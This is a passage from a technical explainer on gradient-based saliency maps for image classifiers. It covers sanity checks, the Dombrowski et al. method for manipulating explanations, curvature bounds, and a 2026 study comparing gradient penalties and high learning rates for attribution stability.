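The normally trained Swin-B, however, was most sensitive in flat areas, so architecture can't explain the edges in the penalized Swin-B's map. That difference doesn't show that the edges explain particular decisions. Adebayo and colleagues did not test networks trained with gradient penalties. Randomizing a penalized network's weights would show how much of its map depends on what it learned, and erasing the highlighted edges would show whether its decisions rely on them.

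Passing the tests is also a low standard. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the weight test as a necessary condition that even the simplest explanation method should meet. It notes that SmoothGrad passes, although its map turns into a noisy edge detector instead of pure noise.

Failing a sanity check may not be conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the images used. It placed two objects in each image, with only one relevant to the label. Both plain gradients and guided backpropagation then highlighted the relevant object and gave clearly different maps for an untrained network. This version of the test is more informative because the researcher knows which object determines the label, although a network could still rely on an unintended cue within that object.

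### How curvature lets an attacker change the map

An attacker can alter an explanation without altering the prediction. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, searched for an image x′ close to the original x that minimizes

‖h(x′) − h_target‖² + γ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²

Here h is the saliency map, g is the network's output, and γ sets how strongly the search preserves that output. In one example, an almost imperceptible change to a photograph of a dog made its map match the map of a cat. In another, the map spelled out a message that it had been manipulated. The attack worked on six explanation methods and several ImageNet networks. The predicted class never changed in the main experiments, and the median change in the output was about 0.001.

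This is possible because the gradient can turn quickly while the output barely moves. Consider the score

s = x₁ + 0.001 · sin(1,000 · x₂)

At x₂ = 0, the score's gradient is (1, 1), so both pixels appear equally important. Raising x₂ by 0.00157 changes the score by only 0.001 but changes the gradient to (1, 0), so the second pixel vanishes from the map.

Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020) bound this effect in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*. The gradient changes by at most the largest curvature (measured by the norm of the matrix of second derivatives) multiplied by the length of the path between the two images. In the example, the largest curvature is 1,000, which gives a bound of 1.57. The actual change is 1.

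The 2019 paper applies this result without changing the trained network. It computes the map from a copy in which a smooth function, softplus, replaces each ReLU. This made manipulation much harder, but the map then describes the smoothed copy rather than the network that makes the predictions. The 2020 paper instead changes the training. It combines softplus with weight decay and a penalty on the second derivatives, which it estimates from random directions to save computation. On CIFAR-10, this combination kept the maps most similar when random noise was added to the images, which is a weaker test than a deliberate attack.

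A gradient penalty limits the gradient's length and does not directly target curvature. The appearance of a normalized map depends instead on the gradient's direction, which can turn at a rate of up to the curvature divided by the gradient's length. Shortening the gradient therefore makes the map more stable only if the curvature falls by a larger factor.

### The trade-offs between stability, accuracy and computation

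A study from May 2026, *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, tested whether an unmasked penalty makes maps more stable in practice. It measured sensitivity by searching for the small change to an image that most alters the direction of its map:

sensitivity = max ‖e(x)/‖e(x)‖ − e(x′)/‖e(x′)‖‖₂, for ‖x′ − x‖₂ ≤ ε

where e is the gradient of a log-probability. The search also includes a small term that discourages changes in the prediction. If α is the angle between the two maps, the distance equals 2 sin(α/2). It is 0 if the direction is unchanged, 1.41 if the maps are at right angles and 2 if the direction is reversed.

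Despite its name, the study's explicit curvature regularization is a squared ℓ2 penalty on the gradient of the correct class's log-probability, the same unmasked penalty that Ross and Doshi-Velez used. The study's own proposal has no penalty and trains with a learning rate close to the highest at which training remains stable. The table gives results on Imagenette, which has ten classes.

| Training | ResNet-50, accuracy | ResNet-50, sensitivity | ViT-B/16, accuracy | ViT-B/16, sensitivity |
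|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Unmasked gradient penalty | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
| High learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |
| Smoother activation during training | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 |
| Smoother activation added afterwards | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 |

On ResNet-50, the penalty reduced average sensitivity from the equivalent of an angle of about 36 degrees to about 6 degrees. It also gave the highest accuracy on both networks, whereas clean accuracy fell on full ImageNet. Imagenette is much smaller, so the penalty may have helped the networks generalize, as Drucker and Le Cun originally intended. These figures show that an unmasked penalty can stabilize explanations, but they don't measure whether the explanations are plausible or faithful.

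The high learning rate gave similar results to the penalty in about a quarter of the time. According to the study, the high learning rate works because large steps tend to move training away from sharply curved regions of parameter space. The study proves that flatter regions also limit the curvature with respect to the input, under assumptions that include training close to convergence. The learning rate still needs tuning, because training diverges if it is too high.

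In the last row of the table, the ResNet-50 with perfectly stable maps was no more accurate than chance, so stability needs to be reported alongside accuracy. A useful network's maps can also be consistently wrong, or stable because the network always relies on the same shortcut.

The study used networks trained from scratch on small datasets and did not test the approach on full ImageNet or on pretrained transformers. The benefit did not reliably extend to attention maps, which show how a transformer weights different parts of an image. With standard attention, a high learning rate could make these maps less stable.

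Better-aligned gradients may also weaken privacy. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, cite evidence that such gradients help attackers reconstruct recognizable faces from the training data. In their own tests, however, adversarial robustness predicted this leakage far better than gradient alignment did.
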